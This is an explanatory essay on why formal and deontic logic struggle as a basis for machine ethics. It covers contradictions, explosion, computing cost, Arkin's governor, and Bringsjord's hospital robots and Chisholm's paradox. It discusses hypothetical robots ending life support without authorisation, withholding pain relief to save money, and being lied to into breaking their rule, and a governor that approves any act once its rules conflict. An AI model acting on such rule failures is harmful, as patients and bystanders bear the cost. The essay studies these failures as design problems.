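# Why formal logic struggles as a basis for machine ethics: contradictory rules, computing cost and guarantees about behaviour

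## What an ethical governor is and how logic expresses duties

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave ethically. One approach is to write ethical standards as rules in a formal language and have a program work out, before the machine acts, what the rules imply. When that program is separate from the rest of the machine and checks what it plans to do, researchers call it an ethical governor. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the machine submits each plan to the governor and the governor rejects any plan containing an action that would break a rule. Some governors can also replace that action with a different one.

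Formal logic is an obvious choice for the job because its rules are explicit, so a person can inspect them, and a logical derivation also explains the verdict. Explanations matter more in ethics than elsewhere. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that drivers put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without giving reasons, but that people are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why. Logic might also make it possible to prove in advance that a machine will keep to its rules.

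Builders who tried to base machine ethics on formal logic ran into rules that contradict each other, reasoning that takes too long, and proofs that cover only part of the machine's actual behaviour. Nallur argues that faster computers can fix the slowness, but that even simple contradictions make it hard to guarantee behaviour. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the logic handles contradictions.

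### Premises, proofs and contradictions

A premise is a statement assumed in an argument, and the conclusion is the statement that is supposed to follow. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, the premises are that if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol, and that it does charge high fees. The conclusion is that only the rich will enrol. Someone might well dispute either premise, but the argument is valid because nobody can consistently accept both and reject the conclusion. A proof is a chain of such steps, each following a fixed rule. The fees example uses modus ponens, the rule that "q" can be inferred from "p" and "if p then q".

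The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains that classical logic is sound, meaning that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness is useful to an ethical governor as long as its premises are true.

What if they can't all be true? A set of statements is consistent if no statement follows from it together with that statement's own negation. From an inconsistent set, classical logic derives every statement whatsoever. Suppose a delivery robot has two sensors, and they disagree about a corridor:

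1. The corridor is clear. (First sensor.)
2. The corridor is not clear. (Second sensor.)
3. Either the corridor is clear or the robot may drive at full speed. (From 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true side.)
4. The robot may drive at full speed. (From 3 and 2, since 2 rules out the other side.)

The permission to drive at full speed was an arbitrary choice, and the same four lines would also prove "the robot may not drive at full speed". Logicians call this explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), the argument is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but William of Soissons found it in the twelfth century. Classical logicians accept it because they count an argument as valid when no possible case makes its premises true and its conclusion false. No possible case makes contradictory premises true,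 so there is no counterexample.

Other logics, called paraconsistent, block the explosion. Because Lewis's argument is so short, they have to drop a step that looks harmless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, this is usually step 4, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". The resulting logic proves less than classical logic, even when the premises are consistent.

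The alternative is to remove contradictions from the premises beforehand, as programmers who run automated reasoning over large databases have tried to do. Such databases contain contradictions because clerks make mistakes or the data come from several sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the cleaning techniques all have limited reach and can't guarantee a consistent result, since no general algorithm can detect logical falsehood. A governor that combines several sensors with rules from several authors can acquire contradictions in the same way.

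### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Classical logic deals in what is true. To express duties it needs extra vocabulary, and deontic logic supplies it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established the subject in its modern form in 1951. Its basic operator is O, which goes in front of a sentence: if p stands for "you return your friend's car by noon", then Op means that it is obligatory that you return the car by noon. (The car is the running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).)

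The other operators can be defined using O and "not" (written ¬). Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, so Fp is short for O¬p. Keeping the car past noon is forbidden because not keeping it past noon is obligatory. Something is permissible if its negation is not obligatory, so Pp is short for ¬O¬p. You may return the car at eleven because you have no duty not to. Something is optional if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden, like buying your friend dinner as thanks.

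This closely resembles the older logic of necessity and possibility, with O in place of "necessarily" and P in place of "possibly". The one difference is that whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas an obligation can be violated, as when someone who ought to return a car by noon doesn't. A logic of duties has to allow for such violations.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the best-known system. It contains all of classical logic, including modus ponens, and adds three principles about O.

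Under one principle, if a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), where the arrow means "if … then". Suppose it ought to be that if you park your friend's car in the street, you lock it, and suppose you ought to park it in the street. Then you ought to lock it.

Another axiom rules out conflict: Op → ¬O¬p. If you ought to return the car by noon, then it is not the case that you ought not to return it by noon. Without this axiom, the same act could be both obligatory and forbidden, so the categories of obligatory, optional and forbidden acts would overlap.

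The remaining principle, that whatever logic alone can prove is also obligatory, is odder. Logic proves that the car will either be back by noon or not, so in SDL it ought to be that the car is back by noon or isn't, which people wouldn't normally consider a duty. Logicians mostly keep the principle because it places SDL in a large and well-studied family of logics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a convenience that few have cared to defend on its merits.

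Suppose q follows from p by logic alone, so that p → q is provable. Then O(p → q) is also provable, and by the principle about conditionals, so is Op → Oq. This means that anyone with a duty also has a duty to do everything it logically entails. Often this is the desired result. For example, if you ought to return the car with a full battery, you ought to return the car. But "you post the letter" also entails "you post the letter or you burn it", so a person with a duty to post a letter also has a duty that burning the letter would satisfy. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses this old puzzle, Ross's paradox, to show that SDL derives too much.

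The axioms can also be explained in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A world is acceptable if everything that ought to be so is so in it. An act is obligatory if it happens in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. SDL requires that there is always at least one acceptable world. The axiom against conflict follows, because if returning the car and not returning it were both obligatory, the car would be both returned and not returned in that world, which is impossible.

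That requirement amounts to an ethical claim that a person's duties never contradict each other. Everyday situations suggest that they can. In a case that Hatschka and colleagues call Plato's dilemma, a woman ought to meet a friend for dinner and also ought to take her child to hospital in an emergency, and she can't do both. It is common sense that the emergency overrides the dinner. SDL cannot express this priority, and in SDL a pair of contradictory obligations implies that everything is obligatory, a result that logicians call deontic explosion.

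### Theorem provers and model checkers

A governor needs software to make its deductions, such as a theorem prover, which takes a list of assumptions and a conclusion and searches for a proof that the conclusion follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) explains that the program may find a proof, establish that none exists, or run out of time or memory. Many provers add the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and look for a contradiction. If they find one, the conclusion must follow. This works well when the assumptions are consistent. When they aren't, the prover can find a contradiction whatever the conclusion is, so it can answer yes to both "may the robot proceed?" and "must the robot stop?".

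How long the search takes depends heavily on strategy. In a small textbook example from the same encyclopedia entry, a brute-force search takes 21 lines to reach a contradiction and derives one formula six times, while a better strategy takes eight lines. Research problems can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Some logics are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always ends with the right yes or no, so designers of provers often use a weaker language to get reliable answers.

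To use a model checker, an engineer describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and names a property that should always hold. The program then checks every state the system can reach. For the traffic lights at a crossroads, the property might be that the two roads never have green at the same time. If the checker finds no state that breaks the property, the property holds throughout the model. For a machine that moves about in the world, the model must also cover the machine's surroundings, and somebody has to foresee what those may contain.

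### Arkin's governor for armed robots

The standard picture of an ethical governor comes from a prototype for armed robots that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented in 2009. Their module sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that does it, and it intercepts any action that involves lethal force. The name alludes to James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Nallur credits the first rule-based governor to a 2006 logic-based proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, while Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin is generally credited with the first ethical reasoning in a machine.

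The governor first turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and other intelligence into simple logical assertions, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or that it is near a cultural landmark. It does this again for each new action. It then fetches its rules. Those from the laws of war are in a long-term store, which operators can change only with special two-key permission, and those for the particular mission are in a short-term store. Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation, with a logical condition that defines when it applies.

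The governor checks prohibitions first. If the condition of any prohibition is true, it vetoes the attack and reports which rule was responsible. If none is true, it looks for an obligation to attack and vetoes the attack if there isn't one.

If an attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It searches through weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does as little other harm as possible. The amount of harm it allows depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5, and ranges from none at 1 to any amount at 5.

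Arkin's team ran the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. An obligation to engage convoys applied and no prohibition did, so the governor compared weapons. The simulation used invented figures, in which a chain gun had a 2% chance of destroying such a convoy and endangered non-combatants within one foot, while a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance and endangered them within 2,000 feet. The governor chose the bomb and a release position that spared both buildings but not necessarily the people in the taxi.

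The ethical governor uses surprisingly little deontic logic. The prototype's conditions were in propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no operators for duty, so checking a rule meant filling in true or false and reading off the result. Contradictions rarely arise either, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation to attack, and holding fire violates no prohibition. Few machines can avoid contradictions so easily. A robot that hands out medicine, for example, can do harm by withholding a drug as well as by giving one.

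The design depends on good evidence. Arkin's team called it "a major assumption" that a robot can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle, and Dennis and Fisher observe that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information up front. If the robot mistakes a hospital for a barracks, the rule protecting hospitals never applies, and the governor approves the attack even though its logic is sound. The damage estimate is also open to doubt. Nallur maintains that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and a simulation with invented weapon figures does little to rebut this.

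The architecture was later adapted for use outside the military. Dennis and Fisher describe a version by Jaeeun Shim and Arkin that monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients can lose facial expression because of the disease, and caregivers may misread them. This governor detects cues such as raised voices, puts them into logical form and responds with a remark or a gesture.

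### Contradiction, cost and guarantee

The difficulties that builders met are easy to run together, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Rules can be consistent in general and still contradict each other when applied to the facts of a particular situation. The woman in Plato's dilemma could keep her appointments and look after her child for years before the two duties collided, and reading the duties beforehand would not have revealed a conflict. More computing power alone would not tell a machine which duty to choose, and Dennis and Fisher expect any machine with several ethical considerations to face such choices.

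Reasoning from rules takes time and memory, which can be a problem even when nothing is wrong with the rules. The severity depends on the deadline. Dennis and Fisher note that software advising a committee can take minutes, whereas a robot that has to prevent an accident has a fraction of a second. Nallur expects better hardware to remove this difficulty.

A guarantee is a proof that the machine's actions will satisfy a stated property under stated assumptions. It can fail even when the rules are consistent and the answers are quick. Programmers may make mistakes in turning the rules into code, or the rules may not express what people value. Dennis and Fisher describe a fairly simple care robot whose ethical principle already divides its options into 13 regions, each with a different combination of considerations. A guarantee can also fail because the evidence is mistaken, as with the hospital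 and the barracks. Contradictory rules make matters worse, because in classical logic they can be used to prove both that the robot will never harm a patient and that it will.

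## The 2006 hospital robot demonstration and the problems its authors named

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform an action only if a program can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. They were replying to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in 2000 that AI would inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally. Nallur counts their proposal as the first rule-based governor.

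Under the proposal, human overseers first pick an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues take no side between ethical theories and would let a hospital combine them, for instance by weighing harms and benefits when it sets painkiller doses but following strict duties on mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into formulas and adds general truths, such as that if noon is later than eleven and eleven is later than ten, noon is later than ten, as well as facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. Every meaningful action the robot takes should come with a proof from these premises that it is at least permissible. The proofs should use natural deduction, which proceeds step by step as mathematicians do, so that the overseers can follow them.

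A robot built this way should meet two conditions:

1. It takes only permissible actions.
2. It performs all the relevant actions that are obligatory for it, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions".

The exception in condition 2 allows for conflicting duties but doesn't specify which duty should take priority. Condition 1 has no exception, so a robot cannot satisfy it when every option breaks some rule.

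### Why proof rather than testing

Engineers who want to know whether to trust a piece of software can run it on test cases, or they can look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Bringsjord and colleagues favour proof because a robot can pass every trial and still do something terrible on the next occasion. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides for a talk, was blunter: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." (Enumerative induction means generalising from a run of observed cases.)

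This criticism of testing is fair, but proofs also have a weakness. They start from premises, and logic alone cannot establish that the premises are true of a particular robot on a particular ward. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, which Bringsjord co-wrote, give the example of a smart home with a rule against intending any harm, even for a good purpose. If its makers had listed the use of electricity as a harm, the rule could stop the house from turning on the lights for an evacuation at night. The reasoning would contain no error, so the makers would have to correct the premises by recording that the use of electricity is harmless or unintended.

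That paper's four authors all agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring machines after deployment are currently essential. Bringsjord and a colleague, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, still hope that one day only formally verified systems will be allowed to take actions with ethical consequences.

### Two robots in intensive care

The 2006 demonstration is set in an imaginary hospital in 2020, where two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and the staff expect to wean her off it as she recovers. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, which only a very expensive drug can control.

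Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can perform *term*, ending its patient's life support without human authorisation so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 can perform *delay*, holding back the pain medication to save money for a hospital that is short of funds.

SDL can express that something ought to be the case, but not who is responsible for it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty that has operators for agents. One operator, written here as ⊙, means that a given robot ought to see to it that something happens, and another, Δ, means that the robot does see to it. The logic is decidable, which means an algorithm can always determine whether a formula follows.

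They then ranked the four possible outcomes, using symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that only measurable utility counts:

| Life support (R1) | Pain medication (R2) | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on | Given on time | +!! (best) |
| Kept on | Delayed | − |
| Ended | Given on time | −! |
| Ended | Delayed | −!! (worst) |

There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and applies to R2, and O* extends it to R1. (Code O is unrelated to the operator O for obligation.) For each code, the program has to determine whether the best outcome provably follows.

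| Code | What the robots ought to do | Outcomes possible if they do it | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | −! or −!! | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support, R2 delays medication | −!! | No |
| O | R2 gives medication on time | +!! or −! | No |
| O* | R2 gives medication on time, R1 keeps life support on | +!! | Yes |

Code O fails because it has no rule for R1. R2 will give the drug, but R1 might still end the other patient's life support, and that possibility alone defeats the proof. O* adds the missing rule, so the overseers should choose it.

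The example is deliberately tiny. O* requires exactly the two acts that define the best outcome, so the proof is short. People had ranked the outcomes beforehand, and none of the four codes contradicts itself. The demonstration is decent evidence that a program can reason from a code to an outcome, but it has little bearing on what happens when there are many rules or the rules conflict.

### From duty to deed

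The proof for O* also rests on what Bringsjord and colleagues call a "natural and key assumption", that the robots meet their obligations. O* implies that R1 *ought* to keep the life support on and that R2 *ought* to give the medication. But the outcomes depend on what the robots do, and agents can violate their obligations.

To bridge the two, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their stringent obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that very obligation. In symbols, for each robot and each state of affairs P:

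⊙(⊙P) → ΔP

Because O* is in force, the robots have their duties, and by assumption they carry them out. One patient therefore stays on life support and the other gets the drug, which is the best outcome.

The codes contain only single obligations, such as R1's obligation to see to it that *term* does not happen, so somebody must also establish that these obligations are stringent. Bringsjord and colleagues assign that task to human overseers working with an interactive reasoning program, and they describe the remaining proofs as easy.

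Because of this assumption, the proof does not show that any actual robot behaves this way. It would still hold if R1 had a bug in the software that turns duties into movements, or if it mistook one patient for another. The proof shows only that O* is the right code for robots that always do what they ought to do. Before letting a robot near a ventilator, a hospital would mainly want to know whether it is such a robot.

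Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, repeated the example without the assumption. They translated the codes into SDL and used a theorem prover, Hyper, to test whether the best outcome could fail to occur in any acceptable world. O* was the only code under which it could not. The proof took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation into Hyper's input format. The reasoning in the 2006 example therefore holds, even in a simpler logic than Horty's.

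But if something is true in every acceptable world, that means only that it ought to happen. The test therefore cannot show whether the best outcome "will come to pass", although Furbach and colleagues describe it that way.

Contradictory codes would break the test. Suppose the overseers put J* and O in force together. R2 then ought to delay the medication and ought not to delay it. No world can satisfy both duties, so no world is acceptable, and there is no acceptable world in which the best outcome fails to occur. The test would therefore come back positive for the best outcome, even though J* requires R1 to end its patient's life support. It would also come back positive for the worst outcome. This problem did not arise in 2006 because none of the four queries combined conflicting codes.

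### The software and Asimov's laws

Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already encoded Horty's logic in 2005, using Athena, Arkoudas's system for writing and checking proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues cite this implementation as evidence that the hospital example works. They add that readers can check the reasoning with any standard theorem prover by rewriting the operators for duty and action as ordinary functions. They had also implemented a logic of knowledge by the same method and found that similar logics could share much of the code. In both cases they implemented only the reasoning, and the hospital and its robots were imaginary.

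Bringsjord and colleagues first illustrated an ethical code with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but they never formalised it. The laws require a more expressive logic than the one in the demonstration. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let a human come to harm through inaction. In their sketch of a formal version, for every x, y and p, if x is a robot, y is a human and p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. That formula covers every robot, every human and every possible state of affairs, whereas the hospital example has two named robots with one action each. They kept the example simple so that a broad readership could follow it, which is reasonable in a magazine article, but the demonstration therefore left out the kind of rule that people would most like a robot to obey.

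### The problems they expected

Bringsjord and colleagues ended by discussing three threats to their approach. The first was that robots will work alongside humans, some of whom will fail in their duties, and the two target conditions do not cover situations where this has already happened.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are duties that arise only because somebody has violated another duty. For example, if a surgeon wrongly refuses to operate, the surgeon ought not to tell the patient that the operation will go ahead. Such duties are common, but standard deontic logic handles them badly. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a 1963 paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which four apparently compatible statements produce a contradiction. They knew of other deontic logics that could handle these duties, and were trying to adapt and mechanise them.

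People can also lie to robots. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with a single ethical rule, which is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot refuses to touch it. The operator then tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot knocks it down. An improved robot trusts its own sensors, but it believes the operator when he says the owner has given him the tower. A third robot stops believing anyone who orders something unethical, which makes it useless to an honest user who mixes up two towers and tries to explain the mistake. The first two robots apply their rule correctly but still knock down the tower because they have a false belief about it, and a better logic of duty wouldn't prevent that.

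The second threat was slow reasoning. The more a logic can express, the longer it takes to reason with. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that "ideal conditions will never obtain", and proofs in the logics they had in mind would be slow to find.

They were still optimistic. Ethical codes are fairly short, and they estimated that the code, the general truths and the facts about the workplace would total no more than four million formulas, though they gave no calculation for this figure. They argued that programs could already reason over sets of roughly that size fast enough, and that yearly competitions between theorem provers showed steady improvement. They also pointed to researchers who were using logic to control robots' perception and movement in real time, which they expected to be more demanding than ethical reasoning.

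Their evidence on large sets of formulas, a 2004 trial in which three programs answered chemistry exam questions, is weaker than it sounds. The fastest program took about two hours to answer 100 questions, which its makers later cut to nine minutes. The slowest ran for more than twelve hours. A robot on a ward may need answers much sooner.

The last threat was that the approach might not be general. It cannot work for every robot in every setting, and Bringsjord and colleagues think it unfair to expect it to. Where humans cannot formulate an ethical code, there is nothing to formalise and the approach is "impotent". The researchers recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in plain English.

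### Stopping to ask a human

Under the proposal, a robot must suspend its behaviour and consult humans if automated reasoning fails to determine whether an action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The humans would investigate using an interactive program that lets them query theorem provers and build the answers into their own arguments. Bringsjord considered human help necessary "because machines are such dim reasoners".

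This is a sensible precaution, and it answers part of the worry about contradictions, since a robot that stops and asks does not have to resolve every dilemma itself. However, the robot stops only when it cannot reach a verdict, and contradictory premises in classical logic let it prove any verdict. A robot that looks only for a proof that an action is permissible will find one and carry on. The designers would have to add a separate check that the premises are consistent, and the robot would have to repeat it whenever the facts changed, because many conflicts appear only in particular situations. Furbach and colleagues show that Hyper can make such checks on small sets of rules.

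Stopping can also do harm. If R2 suspends its behaviour while a team of overseers deliberates, the patient in extreme pain has to wait for the drug, a delay that O* forbids. Nallur raises a similar concern that keeping humans in the loop could slow rescue and treatment after a large accident.

### How Nallur's survey retells it

Nallur summarises the 2006 discussion in one sentence, saying that Bringsjord and colleagues "found" a speed problem that faster computers can remedy and contradictions that make behaviour hard to guarantee. The emphasis is defensible, but several details differ from the original.

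Bringsjord and colleagues foresaw a difficulty and supported it with Chisholm's paradox, a logical derivation. The word "found" suggests an experimental result, but they did not run their robots on contradictory rules and watch the guarantee fail. Their difficulty was also narrower than Nallur's. It concerned what a robot should do after somebody has violated an obligation, and they thought a better deontic logic might deal with it. Nallur's version covers contradictions in general and leaves out this possible remedy, so the obstacle looks more permanent than it did in 2006.

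To speed up reasoning, Bringsjord and colleagues hoped for better theorem provers, and they cited competitions between programs. Nallur's survey adds faster computers as a remedy. It also omits the concession that expressive logics will always be slow to reason with, which would have made its bracketed remark about speed harder to justify.

Nallur's account of the proposal omits the human fallback, which was the original answer to cases that the logic cannot settle. It also omits the warning about robots for which nobody can write a code. Nallur instead raises the related objection that designers must decide in advance which rules to include, so the machine may be unprepared for a situation they did not anticipate. This criticism is stronger than the original one because it applies even where a good code exists. A hospital might have excellent rules on life support and medication but none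 for a visitor who collapses in the corridor.

Contradictions are more prominent in Bringsjord's later work. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) study a machine that must solve an ethical problem using reports from many other machines, which they expect to be inconsistent. In the 2023 joint paper with Nallur and Dennis, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu maintained that formal guarantees are "readily available", since each action is the conclusion of a proof or argument that a program can check. They also acknowledged that the main ethical theories are "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two of them contradict each other, and that their own solution was not yet developed enough to recommend.

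These positions are compatible only if the overseers choose one theory, or a consistent selection from several, before the machine starts work. Nallur and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is realistic. Nallur thinks that more than one principle may apply in any real ethical problem, and that there may never be a fixed procedure for choosing between them. For example, a robot with a camera in a care home has to balance a caregiver's need to see a patient against the patient's wish for privacy in the bedroom. Nallur would have the robot follow the preferences that the people affected have expressed for such cases.

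## What contradictory duties do to a logic, shown by proof

Nallur's claim that contradictions make behaviour hard to guarantee covers several different faults, and they need different remedies.

Some rules clash whatever the facts are. Suppose a care home requires its robot to keep its camera on at all times for safety, and also to keep it off at all times for privacy. A consistency check will find the clash before the robot starts work, and then somebody has to rewrite a rule.

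Situational conflicts are harder to catch in advance. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright describes a state that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. The two laws conflict only when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, doubts that anyone can foresee all such cases. In one example, a self-driving car's route goes straight ahead, but the light is red and a police officer at the scene of an accident is directing the car to the right. The car should turn right, unless a pedestrian the officer hasn't seen is crossing there, in which case it should stop.

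With contrary-to-duty obligations, the duties are compatible. The contradiction comes from how SDL represents them, so a better logic might remove it.

Factual reports can also contradict each other, as those from the two sensors in the corridor did. The rules may then be fine, and the problem is deciding which report to believe.

### Chisholm's paradox

In the version of Chisholm's paradox that Bringsjord and colleagues used in 2006, a surgeon called Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation but doesn't. Let s stand for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it". The story has four premises:

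1. Os. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

Nothing here is far-fetched, and Bringsjord and colleagues were willing to bet that it had happened in some hospital. But SDL derives a contradiction in four more lines:

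5. Os → Ot. (From 2, by the principle about conditionals.)
6. Ot. (From 1 and 5, by modus ponens.)
7. O¬t. (From 3 and 4, by modus ponens.)
8. ¬O¬t. (From 6, by the axiom against conflicting duties.)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 is about what Jones would do if he behaved well throughout, and line 7 is about what he should do now that he hasn't. SDL has only one O, so it represents both as conflicting obligations in the same situation.

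The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers two other translations of the premises that avoid the contradiction, but each makes one of the rules redundant. One replaces premise 2 with s → Ot. Classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, so this new premise follows from the fact that Jones doesn't operate. So does s → O¬t, which would forbid him to tell the patient if he operates. The other translation replaces premise 3 with O(¬s → ¬t), which follows from premise 1 alone, as does O(¬s → t).

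SDL also has a subtler fault, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, you don't turn up, and you therefore ought to apologise on Saturday. In SDL, the two duties together imply a single duty to keep your promise and apologise for breaking it.

The same problem arises in data protection. In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre took two rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation: a company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. For illustration, they added a contractual duty to keep the data if the processing is lawful, and the fact that the company has processed some data unlawfully. In SDL these premises are inconsistent, so they imply every obligation, including an obligation to "kill the boss".

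### What one conflict does to a governor

The duties in Plato's dilemma do conflict. Suppose an assistant program plans the woman's evening, and a governor checks each step, such as ordering a taxi. Her promise requires her to go to the dinner, but her child's emergency requires her to go to the hospital instead. If d stands for "she goes to the dinner", the governor can derive both Od and O¬d.

In SDL, Od implies ¬O¬d, so the premises contradict each other and everything follows from them. If the governor follows the 2006 proposal and allows any action it can prove permissible, it now allows every action, including leaving the child at home alone. Peterson warns that explosion would let artificial agents do anything in cases of conflict. But if the governor, like Arkin's, vetoes any action it finds to be forbidden, the agent cannot act at all, because the governor can also prove that every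 action is forbidden.

An obvious response is to drop the axiom against conflicting duties. Od and O¬d can then both be true without a contradiction. Unfortunately the remaining principles are enough to cause deontic explosion, as Wright shows in a short proof. Here q can be any action at all:

1. Od. (The promise.)
2. O¬d. (The emergency.)
3. O(d and ¬d). (From 1 and 2, because two duties add up to a duty to do both.)
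4. (d and ¬d) → q. (Classical logic derives anything from a contradiction.)
5. O(d and ¬d) → Oq. (From 4, because a duty extends to everything it logically entails.)
6. Oq. (From 3 and 5.)

If q is "she sets fire to the restaurant", it follows that she ought to do so. The same proof with ¬q in place of q gives O¬q, so the act is also forbidden. Everything is then both obligatory and forbidden, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "clearly absurd".

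A governor that vetoes forbidden acts will now block the taxi to the restaurant, the taxi to the hospital and staying at home. A governor built on the 2006 proposal will also block every act, because q is permissible only if ¬q is not obligatory, and ¬q is now obligatory for every q. With the axiom, the governor allowed every act, so dropping it has replaced one failure with another. The woman will still do something this evening, but the governor will not affect which act she chooses.

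### Blocking the explosion

Logicians can stop the proof by giving up line 3, line 4 or line 5, and each choice has a cost.

Paraconsistent logics reject line 4. In an example from Wright, Smith ought either to fight in a war or to perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. It seems clear that Smith ought to perform alternative service, but deriving this requires inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A", which most of these logics don't allow.

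Another approach restricts line 3, so that two duties add up only if it is possible to do both. The explosion can still be derived by another route, although Wright credits this restriction with preventing it. Od implies O(d or q), because going to the dinner entails "going to the dinner or q". Missing the dinner and doing q satisfies both "d or q" and ¬d, so the restriction allows these two duties to be combined, and together they entail q. Every act that is compatible with missing the dinner therefore becomes obligatory again, including setting fire to the restaurant. A stricter version, which adds duties up only if it is permissible to do both, blocks this route.

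Line 5 can be restricted in a similar way, so that a duty extends to its consequences only if the act is permissible. This prevents the explosion, but it also blocks ordinary inferences from any conflicting duty.

Peterson has developed logics that block the explosion by giving up a different rule of inference. They prevent absurd conclusions, but their main limitation, as Peterson acknowledges, is that they give no guidance on what to do, so they don't help the woman choose between her two duties.

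### Repairs that choose between duties

The approaches below can recommend the hospital, provided that somebody has told the program that emergencies matter more than dinners.

Some logics use conditional obligations, replacing "she ought to go to the hospital" with "given an emergency, she ought to go to the hospital". Many of them rank possible worlds from better to worse. Something is obligatory given an emergency if it happens in all the best worlds that contain an emergency. The woman is at dinner in the best worlds overall, where the child is well, but she is at the hospital in the best worlds with an emergency. The duties don't clash because a duty that holds in general need not hold in special circumstances. The same approach resolves the surgeon example, since the duty to tell the patient applies in worlds where Jones operates and the duty not to tell applies in worlds where he doesn't.

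Whoever formalises the rules has to supply the ranking. These logics also give up an inference that a governor badly needs. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) points out that they have trouble getting from "given an emergency, she ought to go to the hospital" and "there is an emergency" to "she ought to go to the hospital".

José Carmo and Andrew Jones recover a restricted form of that inference by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. In the example of the broken promise, you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since nobody can follow both. Benzmüller and colleagues found that the logic does handle the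 data protection case, implying a duty to erase the data without a contradiction.

John Horty, whose logic of agents Bringsjord's group used in 2006, has also treated moral reasons as prioritised defaults. A default is a rule that applies unless something overrides it. The program starts from the facts and builds a consistent set of conclusions, leaving out any default that a stronger one contradicts. If the emergency default outranks the dinner default, the only duty in the set is to go to the hospital. The set doesn't contain both Od and O¬d, so no explosion occurs.

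This approach gives up monotonicity, the property of classical logic that new premises never remove old conclusions. At six o'clock the program can correctly conclude that the woman ought to go to the dinner. When the babysitter rings at half past six, the program has to withdraw that conclusion. People reason this way all the time, but it limits what a proof can guarantee. If a governor proves that an action is permissible, the proof holds only relative to the facts the governor had at the time.

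**Defeasible deontic logic.** This logic uses defeasible rules and a list of which rule beats which. To establish a duty, the program goes through these steps:

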